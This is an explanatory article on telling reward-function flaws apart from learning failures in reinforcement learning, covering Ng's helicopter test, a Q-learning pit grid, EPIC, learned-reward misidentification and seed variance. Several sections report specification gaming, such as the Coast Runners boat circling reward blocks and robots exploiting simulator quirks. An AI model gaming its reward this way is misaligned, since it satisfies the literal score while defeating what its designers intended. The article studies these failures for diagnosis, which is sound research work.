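# Reward flaws versus learning failures in reinforcement learning: how optimizers, hyperparameters and random seeds confuse the diagnosis

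## What a reward flaw and a learning failure are

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to take actions that earn it a high total score. Engineers have used it to play Go and Atari games and to control robots. The program receives a number after it acts, without being told which action was right, and adjusts itself so that actions followed by high numbers become more frequent. If it ends up behaving badly, the numbers may have favoured the wrong behaviour, or training may have failed to reach the behaviour that would have earned the highest total. These faults need different fixes, but someone who sees only the finished behaviour often cannot tell them apart.

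### The parts of a training run

The agent is the program that acts, and the environment is whatever it acts on, such as a simulated robot and its floor, a game, or a grid of squares. At each step, the agent takes an action and the environment moves from its current state to a new one, usually with some chance involved. The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose its actions. The reward function is the formula or program that gives the agent a number at each step.

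*Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) gives a small example. An agent lives on a 6×6 grid with barriers, food in one corner and water in another. It can move, eat or drink. Eating prevents hunger for one step, but only works when the agent isn't thirsty. After the agent drinks, thirst returns with probability 0.1 at each step. The designer wants the agent to spend as many steps as possible without hunger. The number of those steps is the task metric, which is separate from the reward used for training. The reward function can be as simple as four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

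Training tries to raise the return, which is the sum of the rewards over an episode, usually with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. If the rewards at successive steps are r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, the expected return of a policy π under a reward function R is

G(π, R) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ],

where E stands for the average over the chances in the environment and in the policy. The discount factor matters more than its modest place in the formula suggests. A reward of 10 that lies twenty steps away is worth about 8.2 now if γ is 0.99, and about 0.12 if γ is 0.8. In the second case an agent does better to take a reward of 1 on the spot. The reward function is the same in both cases and the best policy is different.

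*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a comparison of methods that automate reward design, describes the usual process as a loop in which designers propose a reward, train a policy, evaluate its behaviour, revise the reward and repeat. Most practitioners do this by hand. In one round of such a loop, Eureka, a system in which a language model writes the reward code, produced eight reward functions for a simulated robot arm that had to press a button. It trained a policy on each for a million environment steps with PPO, a widely used learning algorithm. The best policy succeeded in 89% of attempts and the worst in none. Eureka kept the best reward and continued from there. This is a sensible way to search, but it doesn't show why the worst candidate failed. That reward may have favoured something other than pressing the button, or it may have been right and PPO needed more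 steps or a luckier random seed.

### Several inputs, one behaviour

The trained policy is the output of a procedure with several inputs:

π̂ = Train(R, L, B, z).

Here R is the reward function. L is the learner, which consists of the algorithm, its code and its hyperparameters (settings fixed before training, such as the learning rate). B is the training budget, measured in environment steps, episodes or updates. The seed z is the number that fixes the run's random choices, such as initial weights and exploration. After training, the designer computes the task metric M(π̂) or watches a video of π̂ acting in the environment.

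That one result doesn't identify the input at fault, because many combinations of inputs give the same bad policy. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, raised this problem with the standard way of checking a reward learned from human data, which is to train a policy on it and look at what the policy does. This check makes a good reward look bad whenever the training algorithm fails to optimize it.

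A flawed reward can also produce good behaviour, so behaviour alone does not show whether a reward is flawed. Suppose a user prefers outcome A to B and B to C, but the reward ranks A first, C second and B last. The trained agent goes to A, as the user wants. If A later becomes unreachable, an agent following the same reward goes to C, the outcome the user likes least.

### The two definitions

Let π⋆ be a policy with the highest expected return that any policy can reach under R.

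- There is a **reward flaw** if π⋆ does badly on the task metric: M(π⋆) is low although some other policy would score well.
- There is a **learning failure** if the trained policy earns clearly less return than some other available policy π′ under the same reward: G(π̂, R) is well below G(π′, R).

The definition of a reward flaw does not depend on the learner, budget or seed, so a reward can be flawed before anyone trains an agent on it. A learning failure is defined without the task metric, so a run can also fail to learn a flawed reward. The designer has to choose thresholds for "badly" and "clearly" that suit the task. If several policies tie for the highest return and one of them does badly on the metric, it is reasonable to call the reward flawed, because nothing in it steers the agent away from that policy.

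In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) use a definition similar to the first. In their version of the hunger-and-thirst grid, a reward "encodes the task" when its best policy matches the best policy under a reward that counts the steps without hunger. They also point out that the discount factor is formally part of the environment, but in practice the experimenter chooses it, much like a learning rate. A reward flaw is therefore a flaw in the reward and the discount factor together, and two policies' returns have to be compared under the same discount factor.

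A single run can have both a reward flaw and a learning failure, because the two definitions concern different things. In the boat-racing game Coast Runners, for example, designers wanted the boat to finish the race quickly and added a reward for hitting green blocks along the track. The best policy under that reward was to circle through the same blocks repeatedly. The following table uses invented returns to make the cases easy to compare.

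| What the boat does | Return under the written reward | Finishes the race |
|---|---|---|
| Circles the green blocks | 100 | No |
| Drives the course | 60 | Yes |
| Grinds against a wall | 5 | No |

The reward is flawed whatever the trained boat does, because circling earns the most. If the boat circles, that flaw fully explains its behavior. If it grinds against the wall, there is also a learning failure. A better learner would then make the boat circle, while a better reward might leave it stuck at the wall. Either fix alone would seem to have failed, so a designer might wrongly abandon it.

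A trained boat that drives the course is an odd case. It earns a reward of 60 when 100 was available, so the learner has fallen short, but its behavior happens to suit the designer. The boat does well on the task metric, though the next improvement to the learner could lead it to leave the course for the higher reward.

### Causes that are neither

Some bad behaviour comes from neither a reward flaw nor a learning failure. A simulator bug can make a task impossible. An agent can lack an observation it needs. If the thirst signal is hidden from the agent on the grid, for example, it can't know why eating sometimes fails. The evaluation can also be broken. In the experiments of *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, people who looked at the video clips found that the model grading them was scoring some in which the camera angle hid the outcome. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*,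 a practitioner's book on reinforcement learning for language models, devotes a chapter to "Six Non-Algorithm Failures". Because such problems can look like a reward flaw or a learning failure, they are worth ruling out before arguing about the reward or the learner.

### A correct reward that the learner cannot use

For many tasks, the most faithful reward is also the simplest: 1 for success and 0 for everything else. It is easy to write and hard to get wrong, but it is sparse, meaning that nearly every step earns nothing. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024) explains why such a reward is often useless in practice. An agent that receives no reward signal has nothing to update from, so it keeps acting more or less at random until it stumbles on a success.

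That can take a very long time. Suppose success requires twenty correct choices in a row, each between two options, and the untrained agent picks at random. The chance of success in one episode is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. In 10,000 episodes, the agent has less than a 1% chance of receiving the reward even once. Until it does, a run with this reward looks exactly like a run with a reward that is always zero.

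Singh and colleagues observed a milder version on their grid. They trained agents with Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a running estimate of the future reward from each action in each state, and gave each agent a lifetime of 75,000 steps. They tried 3,240 reward functions. The simplest kind gave a positive reward when the agent was not hungry and zero otherwise, which is almost exactly the designer's own measure. Agents trained with even the best reward of this kind did very poorly. The winning function gave rewards of 1.0 and 0.5 for the two states without hunger. It penalized the agent by 0.05 for being hungry and thirsty but by only 0.01 for being hungry and not thirsty, which in effect encouraged it to go to the water.

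They guess that the cause was how the rewards interacted with the agents' initial value estimates, which were close to zero. If the rewards along the way are negative, an action the agent has tried soon looks worse than one it has not, so the agent explores. Rewards that never go below zero don't encourage exploration in this way. Gleave and colleagues note that subtracting a constant from every reward does not change which policies are best in a discounted problem that never ends. If the guess is right, two rewards with the same best policies can therefore lead a given learner to quite different results in a given time. Q-learning reaches the best policy under either reward given unlimited experience, so the shortfall comes from using this learner with this limited amount of experience.

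This is a learning failure because the best policy under the sparse reward is the one the designer wants, and the trained policy earns far less than that policy would. Even so, the easiest repair may well be to change the reward. Adding a small reward for reaching the water takes one line of code, whereas exploring a million times longer takes far more compute. The diagnosis identifies where the shortfall arose, which need not be the part the designer can most easily change.

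Distinguishing a reward flaw from a learning failure helps the designer decide what a new reward must preserve. If the best policy under the old reward was already the right one, the new reward should speed up learning without changing that policy. One kind of reward shaping (adding intermediate rewards to make a task easier to learn) is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged. The designer assigns a number Φ(s) to every state s, for instance a higher one nearer the goal, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from s to the next state s′. When the additions are discounted and summed over an episode, they cancel except for −Φ of the starting state and a final term that shrinks towards zero as the episode grows longer. No policy can influence the starting state, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Devidze cautions that finding a helpful Φ takes deep knowledge of the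 task. The rewards for the boat's green blocks were also a form of shaping, but they did not cancel, and adding them to speed up learning introduced a reward flaw.

Singh and colleagues define the optimal reward as the one whose trained agent scores highest on the designer's measure. Under this definition, a reward from which the agent cannot learn is a bad reward, so the distinction between reward flaws and learning failures disappears. The definition is sensible for choosing a reward, and *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) adds that a limited agent can serve its designer better with goals that differ from the designer's own. The definition is less helpful for diagnosis, because the same four reward numbers on the same grid could switch between good and bad when the learning rate changed. Blaming the reward would then mean little more than saying that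 the result was poor.

### DeepMind's line, and what it takes for granted

The best-known way to distinguish reward flaws from learning failures comes from DeepMind. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define specification gaming as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. They had collected around 60 examples, and they attribute such behaviour to misspecification of the task "rather than any flaw in the RL algorithm". For algorithm developers, they even consider it a good sign, because the agent has found a new way to do what the objective rewarded.

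In their Lego example, the designers wanted a robot to put a red block on top of a blue one, and they rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent flipped the red block over instead. If the two blocks are equally tall, flipping raises the bottom face about as high as stacking does. The specification is at fault here because the reward hardly distinguishes the two outcomes, and flipping is much easier.

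Blaming the reward is right in these cases because the agent did well by the reward as written. By definition, gaming requires behaviour that satisfies the literal objective. A robot that knocks the red block off the table doesn't satisfy it, so its behaviour alone is no evidence that the reward is flawed. The account therefore assumes that the agent optimized well. That is a fair assumption for a collection of cases in which agents had found ways to get high reward, but in a new case it needs to be checked before strange behaviour is called gaming.

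Krakovna and colleagues make a similar point. They observe that a very good algorithm may find an intricate solution far from the intended one, while a poorer algorithm misses it and ends up closer to what the designer wanted, as with the boat that drives the course. They also draw the line somewhat differently from the two definitions above, because they count the training environment as part of the specification. When a simulated robot learned to hook its legs together and slide along the ground by exploiting a quirk of the simulator, they classified the task as misspecified. Someone trying to fix the robot would still want to know that the bug was in the simulator's physics and not in the reward code.

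*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* examines the walking and crawling rewards that come with HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for a simulated humanoid. Of 67 trained policies, 9 earned more than 75% of the reference reward, and human raters judged all 9 unnatural. That might have been a quirk of the training, so the researchers also wrote two policies by hand, one that hops along facing backwards and one that rocks in place. Both earned comparable reward. This shows that the rewards can be high for movement that no one would call walking or crawling, whichever learner is used. The researchers did not establish whether an ordinary walk would earn even more. If it would, the best policy under the reward might be a good one, and the unnatural gaits would be at least partly a learning failure.

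## Testing whether the bad behaviour is what the reward asks for

Once the simulator, observations and evaluation code have passed inspection, the designer compares the trained policy that behaves badly with a reference policy from outside the training run. The reference can be a person at the controls, a hand-written script or a planning program. The designer runs both policies in the same environment and scores each with the written reward and the task metric. This usually needs no further training, and the reference doesn't have to be perfect.

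### What each result permits

The trained policy has already done badly on the task metric, so the inference depends on how the reference does.

| Return of the reference under the written reward | The reference does well on the task metric | The reference also does badly on the task metric |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly higher than the trained policy's | There is a learning failure. The reward ranks these two policies correctly. | There is a learning failure. The best policy under the reward may be good or bad. |
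| The same or lower | The reward fails to rank the better policy higher. A reward flaw is likely but not proven. | Nothing follows about either fault. Try another reference. |

Learning has failed, by definition, if another available policy has a clearly higher return than the trained one. One such reference policy is enough to prove a learning failure, whatever that policy does.

A reward flaw is harder to prove because it is a claim about the best policy under the reward, which the designer may never have seen. The designer has to show that some badly behaved policy earns more than any well-behaved policy could. A well-behaved reference that earns less than the trained policy is some evidence of this, but another well-behaved policy might earn more than both. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) makes a similar point about a formal property called hackability. A reward is hackable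 if it ranks at least one pair of policies in the wrong order, but this alone does not determine whether training will produce a good or bad policy. Failing to find a well-behaved reference that earns more than the trained policy proves even less, because the search may have been poor.

The comparison can also show a learning failure without showing a reward flaw. In Coast Runners, for example, a reference policy that drives the course earns more than a trained boat that grinds against a wall, so learning has failed. But neither policy circles the green blocks, so the comparison doesn't show that circling earns the most. A second reference that earns a lot while behaving badly is therefore worth trying to write.

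Both returns are averages over episodes, so the gap between them has to be larger than chance would produce. If returns vary between episodes with a standard deviation of 20, running each policy for ten episodes gives the difference a standard error of about 9, and a gap of 5 could easily be chance. The comparison also requires the same starting states, episode length and discount factor for both policies.

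### Ng's helicopter

Andrew Ng taught this comparison using the example of an autonomous helicopter in his Stanford lecture slides, *Advice for applying Machine Learning*. The engineers build a simulator, choose a cost function (a reward function with its sign reversed), and run a reinforcement learning algorithm that looks for the controller with the lowest cost. The cost is the squared distance between the helicopter's position and the desired position. The resulting controller flies much worse than the human pilot, and the engineers must decide whether to improve the simulator, the cost function or the algorithm.

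In Ng's procedure, the simulator is at fault if the controller flies well in simulation but badly on the real helicopter. Otherwise, the engineers compare the cost of the human's flying with the controller's. If the human's cost is lower, the algorithm has failed to minimize the cost. If the human's cost is the same or higher, the cost function is at fault, because minimizing it does not produce good flight. This could happen if the controller held its position with violent corrections. Squared distance doesn't measure jerkiness, so a pilot who flew smoothly but drifted by a metre would have a higher cost.

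A recording of the lecture went online in May (*Lecture 19*, 2009). In the draft textbook *Machine Learning Yearning*, Ng (2018) later named the comparison the Optimization Verification test and extended it to any system that searches for the highest-scoring output. Suppose someone says "I love machine learning" and a speech recognizer outputs "I love robots". If the scoring function gives the correct sentence the higher score, the search missed it; otherwise, the scoring function is wrong. Ng recommends running the test on every error and counting how many come from each cause. If 95% come from the scoring function, even a perfect search would remove only about 5% of the errors.

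Counting each kind of failure makes sense for robots too. A policy can fail from some starting positions because it never learned a manoeuvre, and from others because the reward favours the wrong manoeuvre. A single average return would not separate the two.

Ng adds that a human pilot is a good enough reference because the reference only has to beat the current output. That is true of the rule that blames the algorithm, but the rule that blames the reward is less reliable, because a good but clumsy reference can trigger it even when the reward has no flaw.

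### A grid small enough to solve exactly

*Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026) describes a browser tool for teaching Q-learning, the algorithm that Singh and colleagues used on their hunger-and-thirst grid. The agent starts in one corner of a 5×5 grid, and the goal is in the opposite corner, eight steps away. Two pits each lie four steps from the start. Reaching the goal or a pit ends the episode. The goal gives a reward of 10, every step that doesn't end the episode gives −0.1, and the discount factor is 0.95. Falling into a pit normally gives −10, but students can change that value.

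With the pit reward set to +5, Jueng trained agents for 600 episodes each with ten different seeds, and all ten ended up walking into a pit. All ten did so again with the pit reward set to +20, so someone watching the agents would see no difference.

The best return is easy to work out by hand, because the only sensible plans are to walk straight to the goal or straight to the nearest pit. The last step carries no step cost. Walking to the goal therefore means paying 0.1 seven times and then collecting 10, which the discount factor has by then shrunk seven times:

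−0.1 × (1 + 0.95 + … + 0.95⁶) + 0.95⁷ × 10 = −0.603 + 6.983 = 6.38.

Walking to a pit means paying 0.1 three times. If the pit is worth 5, the return is

−0.1 × (1 + 0.95 + 0.95²) + 0.95³ × 5 = −0.285 + 4.287 = 4.00.

If the pit reward is 20, the return is −0.285 + 17.147 = 16.86. The two plans have equal returns when the pit reward P satisfies 0.857 × P − 0.285 = 6.38, which gives P = 7.774.

Jueng obtained these values with value iteration, an algorithm that computes the best possible return from every square. It starts with a guess for each square and repeatedly corrects it using the rewards and values of the neighbouring squares, until the values stop changing. Because it calculates directly from the written reward and the rules of the grid, it cannot miss the goal through lack of exploration. Booth and colleagues used the same algorithm to check rewards that practitioners had written.

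At +5, the best policy still goes to the goal, and the agents that walked into the pit gave up more than a third of the available return, so this is a learning failure and not a flaw in the reward. The pit is closer, and falling into it ends the episode before the agent can find anything better. According to Jueng, 100% of the training episodes ended in a pit, so the agents had practically no experience of the goal. At +20, going to the pit is the best policy, and the agents learned it, so the flaw is in the reward. Better exploration might fix the +5 result but would not help at +20. Jueng admits to first reading the +5 result as reward hacking.

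The same agents reach the goal when the pit carries a penalty of 10, so the learner can solve this grid, and the edit to the reward caused the failure. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) describes a general form of this problem for policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly towards actions that earned more. Training can stall near a bad output if that output starts out more likely than the best one and earns more than the starting policy's average, even though the best output still earns the highest reward. Q-learning works differently, but a pit worth 5 fits this description well.

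Whether the bad behaviour is optimal also depends on the discount factor. If it is 0.85 instead of 0.95, walking to the goal has a discounted return of 2.75, while walking to a pit with a reward of 5 has a return of 2.81. An agent that walks into the pit has then learned correctly. Someone who computed the optimum with one discount factor and trained with the other would mistake a reward flaw for a learning failure, or the reverse.

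The grid also shows how a poor reference can lead to the wrong diagnosis. Suppose the designer can't compute the optimum and instead records a student who wanders to the goal in twenty steps. Under the +5 reward, that walk earns only 2.53 because of the extra step penalties and heavier discounting, while the trained agent earns 4.00 by walking into the pit. The student does better on the task metric but earns less reward, so under Ng's rule the designer would blame the reward. The reward does rank this pair wrongly, but its best policy goes to the goal. If the student had taken fourteen steps, the walk would have earned 4.16, and the designer would have correctly blamed the learner. Before blaming a reward, the designer should therefore improve the reference's score under that reward as far as possible, for example by removing detours.

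### References for larger problems

Basic value iteration needs a table of every state, which is impossible for a robot with dozens of continuously varying joint angles. In such cases, the designer has to use whatever policies are available.

Human demonstrations are the obvious reference when a person can operate the same machine, but a recording of a person's own body is riskier. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2026), a paper on training simulated humanoids in stages, warns that a reference motion can be wrong in a way that no reward design can repair. If the robot's joints can't perform the motion, no policy can earn its high reward, so that reward isn't evidence about the learner. The reference has to run in the same environment as the learner, with the same body and controls. *Beyond Reward Hacking* adds that the evaluation code can bias a statistic even without any training, so a surprising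 score on the task metric is worth checking too.

A planner is a program that tries out action sequences in a simulator and carries out the one that scores highest under the written reward, without needing a trained policy. In Language to Rewards, one of the methods that *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* covers, a language model sets the weights of a reward and a planner optimizes that reward directly. If a planner gets more reward than the trained policy, there is a learning failure. A lower score may only mean that the planner simulated too few steps ahead.

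The best of many training runs can also be a reference for the others. If one run earned 80 and another earned 30 under the same reward, the second has a learning failure. This takes more compute than the other options, and it can't detect the failure if every run gets stuck in the same place, as in the pit worth 5. A policy trained on a different reward can be more useful because it may have learned to reach states the first learner never visited, but its return still has to be calculated with the reward under test.

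Scripts are particularly good at showing that a reward function gives high scores to absurd behaviour, as the backwards-hopping and rocking policies in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* did. HumanoidBench's walking reward multiplies together terms for an upright, standing posture, forward speed near 1 metre per second and low effort. None of these terms depends on which way the robot faces, which would explain how a backwards hop can score well.

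The diagnosis still needs a competent ordinary walk for comparison, because these scripts behave as badly as the trained policies. If that walk earned less reward than the trained policies, the case for a reward flaw would be strong.

Before training, the same researchers also ran a quick automated check that each candidate reward gave a scripted expert a higher score than a random policy. The check rejected none of roughly 600 candidates, and they dropped it. Almost any sensible reward will score an expert above a random policy, but it is harder to score the expert above a policy that is good at the wrong thing.

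### Rewards learned from data

For many tasks, nobody writes the reward by hand. A neural network learns it, for instance from people's choices between pairs of recordings. Because training a policy on such a reward and watching it mixes the two failures, Gleave and colleagues proposed comparing reward functions directly, without training anything. Their measure is called EPIC, for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, and it compares two rewards in these steps:

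1. Choose a collection of transitions on which to compare the rewards. A transition is a state s, an action a and the next state s′. The choice of collection is called the coverage distribution.
2. Remove any potential-based shaping from each reward R, meaning the kind that adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) and leaves the best policy unchanged. EPIC does this by replacing R(s, a, s′) with

   R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

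   where the average runs over randomly chosen states S and S′ and a random action A.
3. Compute the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over the coverage distribution. Correlation ignores scale, so doubling every reward has no effect.
4. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2). It is 0 for a perfect correlation, about 0.71 for none, and 1 for rewards that are exact opposites.

A two-state example illustrates the adjustment in step 2. The agent can move between a state A and a goal G, or stay put, and it gets a reward of 1 for every move that ends in G. We then shape that reward with Φ(G) = 10, Φ(A) = 0 and γ = 0.9.

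| Move | Plain reward | Shaped reward | Either reward after step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to A | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| A to G | 1 | 10 | 0.5 |
| G to A | 0 | −10 | −0.5 |
| G to G | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

For the move from A to G under the shaped reward, the average reward for leaving G is −5, the average for leaving A is 5, and the overall average is 0. Step 2 therefore gives 10 + 0.9 × (−5) − 5 − 0 = 0.5. The EPIC distance between the two columns of rewards is 0 even though they look unrelated, which is right because they have the same best policies.

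Gleave and colleagues also proved that the return lost by following the best policy for the learned reward is at most 16K‖R‖/(1 − γ) times the distance. R is the true reward, ‖R‖ measures the size of its values, and K is large if the best policies often make transitions that the coverage distribution rarely includes. With γ = 0.99, the multiplier is 1,600K‖R‖. The bound is too loose to predict a return, but it guarantees that the loss approaches zero as the distance does.

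They tested the measure on a maze in which a point has to get around a wall. A policy trained on the true reward had a return of −5.19. Two learned rewards were at distances of 0.036 and 0.069 from the true one, and policies trained on them had returns of −5.47 and −5.57. Two others were at distances of 0.57 and 0.78, and their policies had returns of −27.3 and −30.7. The distances thus predicted fairly well which rewards would work.

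The researchers then built a reward to make the distance measure misleading. It matched the true reward everywhere except near one spot on the far side of the wall, where it was higher than at the goal. Random movement rarely reached that spot. When the coverage distribution came from random movement alone, the distance to the true reward was 0.017, smaller than for any learned reward, yet a policy trained on the built reward scored −30.4. When they added transitions from an expert's route around the wall, the distance rose to 0.397.

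EPIC needs a trusted reward for comparison, and designers seldom have one outside benchmarks. It also doesn't measure how easily a given learner can use a reward. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* found almost no correlation between a reward's distance from the benchmark's own reward and how well the trained policies did.

Tien, He and colleagues (2022) ran the return comparison on learned rewards in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They used the known true reward in three simulated robot tasks to label the better recording in each of 52,326 pairs. A neural network learned a reward from these labels, and it picked the better recording in 93% to 98% of new pairs. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward, and scored both policies under both rewards. The table lists the policy trained on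 the learned reward first.

| Task | Return under the learned reward | Return under the true reward | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 45.0 against 3.4 | −42.7 against −5.6 | 10% against 83% |
| Feeding a person | 277.2 against 124.0 | −27.4 against 128.9 | 60% against 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 16.6 against 10.3 | −47.2 against 248.4 | 1% against 97% |

In each task, the policy trained on the learned reward did badly but earned more of that reward than the successful policy did. Tien and colleagues conclude that poor training does not explain the failures. A good policy that earns even more of the learned reward might exist, as in the grid, but other evidence makes this unlikely. In the feeding data, nearly every spoon approached the mouth from the front. The network therefore learned to reward a low signed distance, which keeps falling as the spoon moves past the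 mouth and behind the person's head. In the reaching task, the arm folded up and spun because high speed was weakly correlated with high reward in the data.

These policies had moved into states that the recordings barely covered, which also affects EPIC. When Tien and colleagues measured EPIC distances on the recorded states, rewards learned from noisy labels looked closer to the true reward than rewards learned from clean labels. The order reversed on the states that the policies visited during reinforcement learning.

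### Scoring a policy's failures before training

A designer who already has a starting policy can run part of the comparison before any reinforcement learning. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied robots that had first learned from demonstrations and then trained further on a visual reward model, a network that scores camera images against an instruction. When the instruction was to open the middle drawer, training on a reward model called Robometer raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points, but it also raised the rate at which the robot failed and opened the upper drawer instead by 10.9 points. Training with the simulator's own completion signal raised success by 13.9 points and left wrong-drawer failures roughly unchanged. The learner was the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the reward.

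Robometer barely separated successes from wrong-drawer failures, scoring 0.54 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The usual checks had not revealed this because its score across all failures was 0.85. Most of those failures were easy to tell from successes, since the robot had accomplished little.

Luo and colleagues propose running the starting policy once, labelling each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or some other failure, and scoring every attempt with the candidate reward. Their check flags the reward if the wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they could replace. On the drawer task, a wrong-drawer failure could replace any other attempt, so the comparison is with the overall average.

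The reasoning comes from a common form of training that penalizes the policy for straying from where it started. If β is the strength of the penalty, the ideal result multiplies the probability of each attempt τ by a factor that grows with its reward:

π(τ) ∝ π₀(τ) · exp(r(τ)/β),

where π₀ is the starting policy. With a strong penalty, a kind of attempt becomes more common exactly when its average reward is above the overall average.

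At the start of training, 17% of the drawer attempts succeeded, with an average score of 0.64, and 14% opened the wrong drawer, with an average of 0.61. The overall average was 0.32, so the remaining attempts averaged about 0.18. Suppose β is 0.5 and every attempt scores its group's average. Under the formula, successes would then rise from 17% to 30% and wrong-drawer failures from 14% to 23%. The measured values after training were about 27% and 25%. Both groups grow as attempts that accomplished little become less common.

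This resembles the pit worth 5, since a bad outcome scores lower than the best outcome but well above what the policy usually achieves. Successes still score higher on average than wrong-drawer failures, so the reward ranks the groups correctly, but limited training makes one of the failures more common. Stronger optimization doesn't necessarily help. In a related experiment that restricted the policy to 24 fixed noise patterns, wrong-drawer attempts received the highest scores. Two runs that concentrated on those scores ended with lower success rates, which looks much more like a reward flaw.

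On a second task, the robot had to stack a red cube and avoid a decoy. The starting policy chose a cube by its position, so stacking the decoy competed with stacking the target. In one arrangement, decoy stacks scored 0.67 on average and correct stacks 0.55. The check predicted that training would favour the decoy, and training raised decoy stacks from 20% to 69%. In two other arrangements, the check predicted no such problem, and decoy stacks disappeared. The check was right in all nine studies that Luo and colleagues report, and they had made seven of the predictions before training. The check took between 120 and 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for a single training run.

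The nine studies cover only two tasks. The check requires the designer to know which attempts compete with each other, and it can score only behaviour that the starting policy already shows. If the starting policy never spun its arm, the check would miss that spinning increases the reward.

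## Repeating the run with other random seeds

If a reference policy is hard to obtain or doesn't settle the question, the designer can retrain with only the seed changed. The reward, learner and training budget stay the same, so the best policy under the reward does too. If one run behaves well and another badly, the reward alone can't explain the difference.

### What a seed changes

The seed is the starting point of the formula that produces a program's random numbers, so the same seed gives the same numbers in the same order. These numbers determine the initial weights, the exploration and often the starting state of each episode.

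*GzDRL* (2026), which presents a system for training agents in the Gazebo robot simulator, ran PPO on a hovering task five times with the same seed and five times with different seeds. Each run lasted 500,000 steps. The learning curves, which plot performance against training steps, coincided for the runs with the same seed and spread widely for the others. The simulator's seed was the same in all ten runs, so the spread came from the learning program's random choices.

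Other software may not repeat a run so exactly. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues point out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) that calculations on graphics processors can vary even with a fixed seed. *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) examines such sources of randomness one at a time. Where the randomness comes from matters little for a diagnosis, because two runs with different results are both samples of what the learner does.

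Small early differences can grow because the policy collects its own data. Suppose an agent can press one of two buttons. Button A always gives a reward of 1. Button B gives 3 or 0 with equal chance, for an average of 1.5. The agent tries each button once, and from then on it presses whichever has the higher average so far. In half of all runs, the first press of B gives 0, so the agent never presses B again and never collects the data that could correct its estimate. A program that learned from a fixed record of a thousand presses of each button would almost certainly prefer B.

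The same thing can happen to a neural network. *Let's Play Again* (2019), a study of agents that play Atari games, notes that poor initial weights or unlucky early actions can lead an agent to a local optimum where it never earns a high reward. A local optimum is a policy that small changes don't improve.

Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared how much runs vary in reinforcement learning and in supervised learning, where the data don't depend on the program's choices. They trained each system 100 times and measured the gap between the 5th and 95th percentile runs as a share of the range of possible scores. The gap was at most 5% in their supervised learning experiments and averaged 29% for PPO over 21 simulated control tasks.

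### Ten identical runs, two different curves

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) gave the best-known demonstration in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*. They trained agents ten times with the TRPO algorithm on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, changing only the seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and plotted each group's average learning curve. The curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, and a t-test comparing them over the whole of training gave p = 0.0016.

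A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large when the groups don't really differ. All ten runs used the same learner, so a p-value this small should turn up in about one in 600 such experiments. The split may have been unusually uneven, since ten runs can form two groups of five in 126 ways, or the t-test may suit such data badly. A researcher with five runs each of two algorithms could easily have mistaken a result like this for a real difference between them.

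The effect of the seed also depends on the task. Henderson and colleagues ran PPO five times on HalfCheetah and found an average return of 3,043, with a 95% confidence interval from 1,920 to 4,165. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the average was 2,715 and the interval was much narrower, from 2,589 to 2,847. They also found that averaging fewer than five runs, or reporting only the best of several, was not uncommon in published work.

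Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, give a similar example. They compared two learners on HalfCheetah with five seeds each, and scored each run by its average return over the last 100 evaluation episodes. They used Welch's t-test, which divides the difference between the two averages by its standard error:

t = (x̄₁ − x̄₂) / √(s₁²/N + s₂²/N).

Here x̄₁ and x̄₂ are the averages, s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations between runs, and N is the number of runs in each group. The p-value was 0.031, below the usual threshold of 0.05. A bootstrap, which repeatedly redraws runs from the sample to see how much the averages vary, gave a range of 259 to 1,564 for the difference. Both methods indicated a real difference even though the two learners performed equally well.

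A significance threshold of 0.05 produces a false positive in one of every 20 comparisons between equally good algorithms, even when the test's assumptions hold. Someone who tries many changes will therefore find a few that only seem to help. Colas and colleagues recommend correcting for this, for example by dividing the threshold by the number of comparisons.

### How many runs a question needs

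More runs also make it less likely that a test will miss a real difference. Verma's *What Broke & Why* gives the standard formula for the number of runs in each group:

n = 2(z₁ + z₂)² (σ/Δ)².

Δ is the difference the designer wants to detect, and σ is the standard deviation between runs. For a significance threshold of 0.05 and an 80% chance of detecting Δ, z₁ is 1.96 and z₂ is 0.84, so n is about 16(σ/Δ)². If the standard deviation between seeds is 20 points, it takes about 16 runs of each reward to detect a difference of 20 points and about 63 to detect a difference of 10. The smallest difference that five runs of each can reliably detect is about 1.8 standard deviations, or somewhat more because σ has to be estimated.

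The repeated runs are training runs, because testing one trained policy for a thousand episodes measures that policy precisely but doesn't show how training with another seed would turn out.

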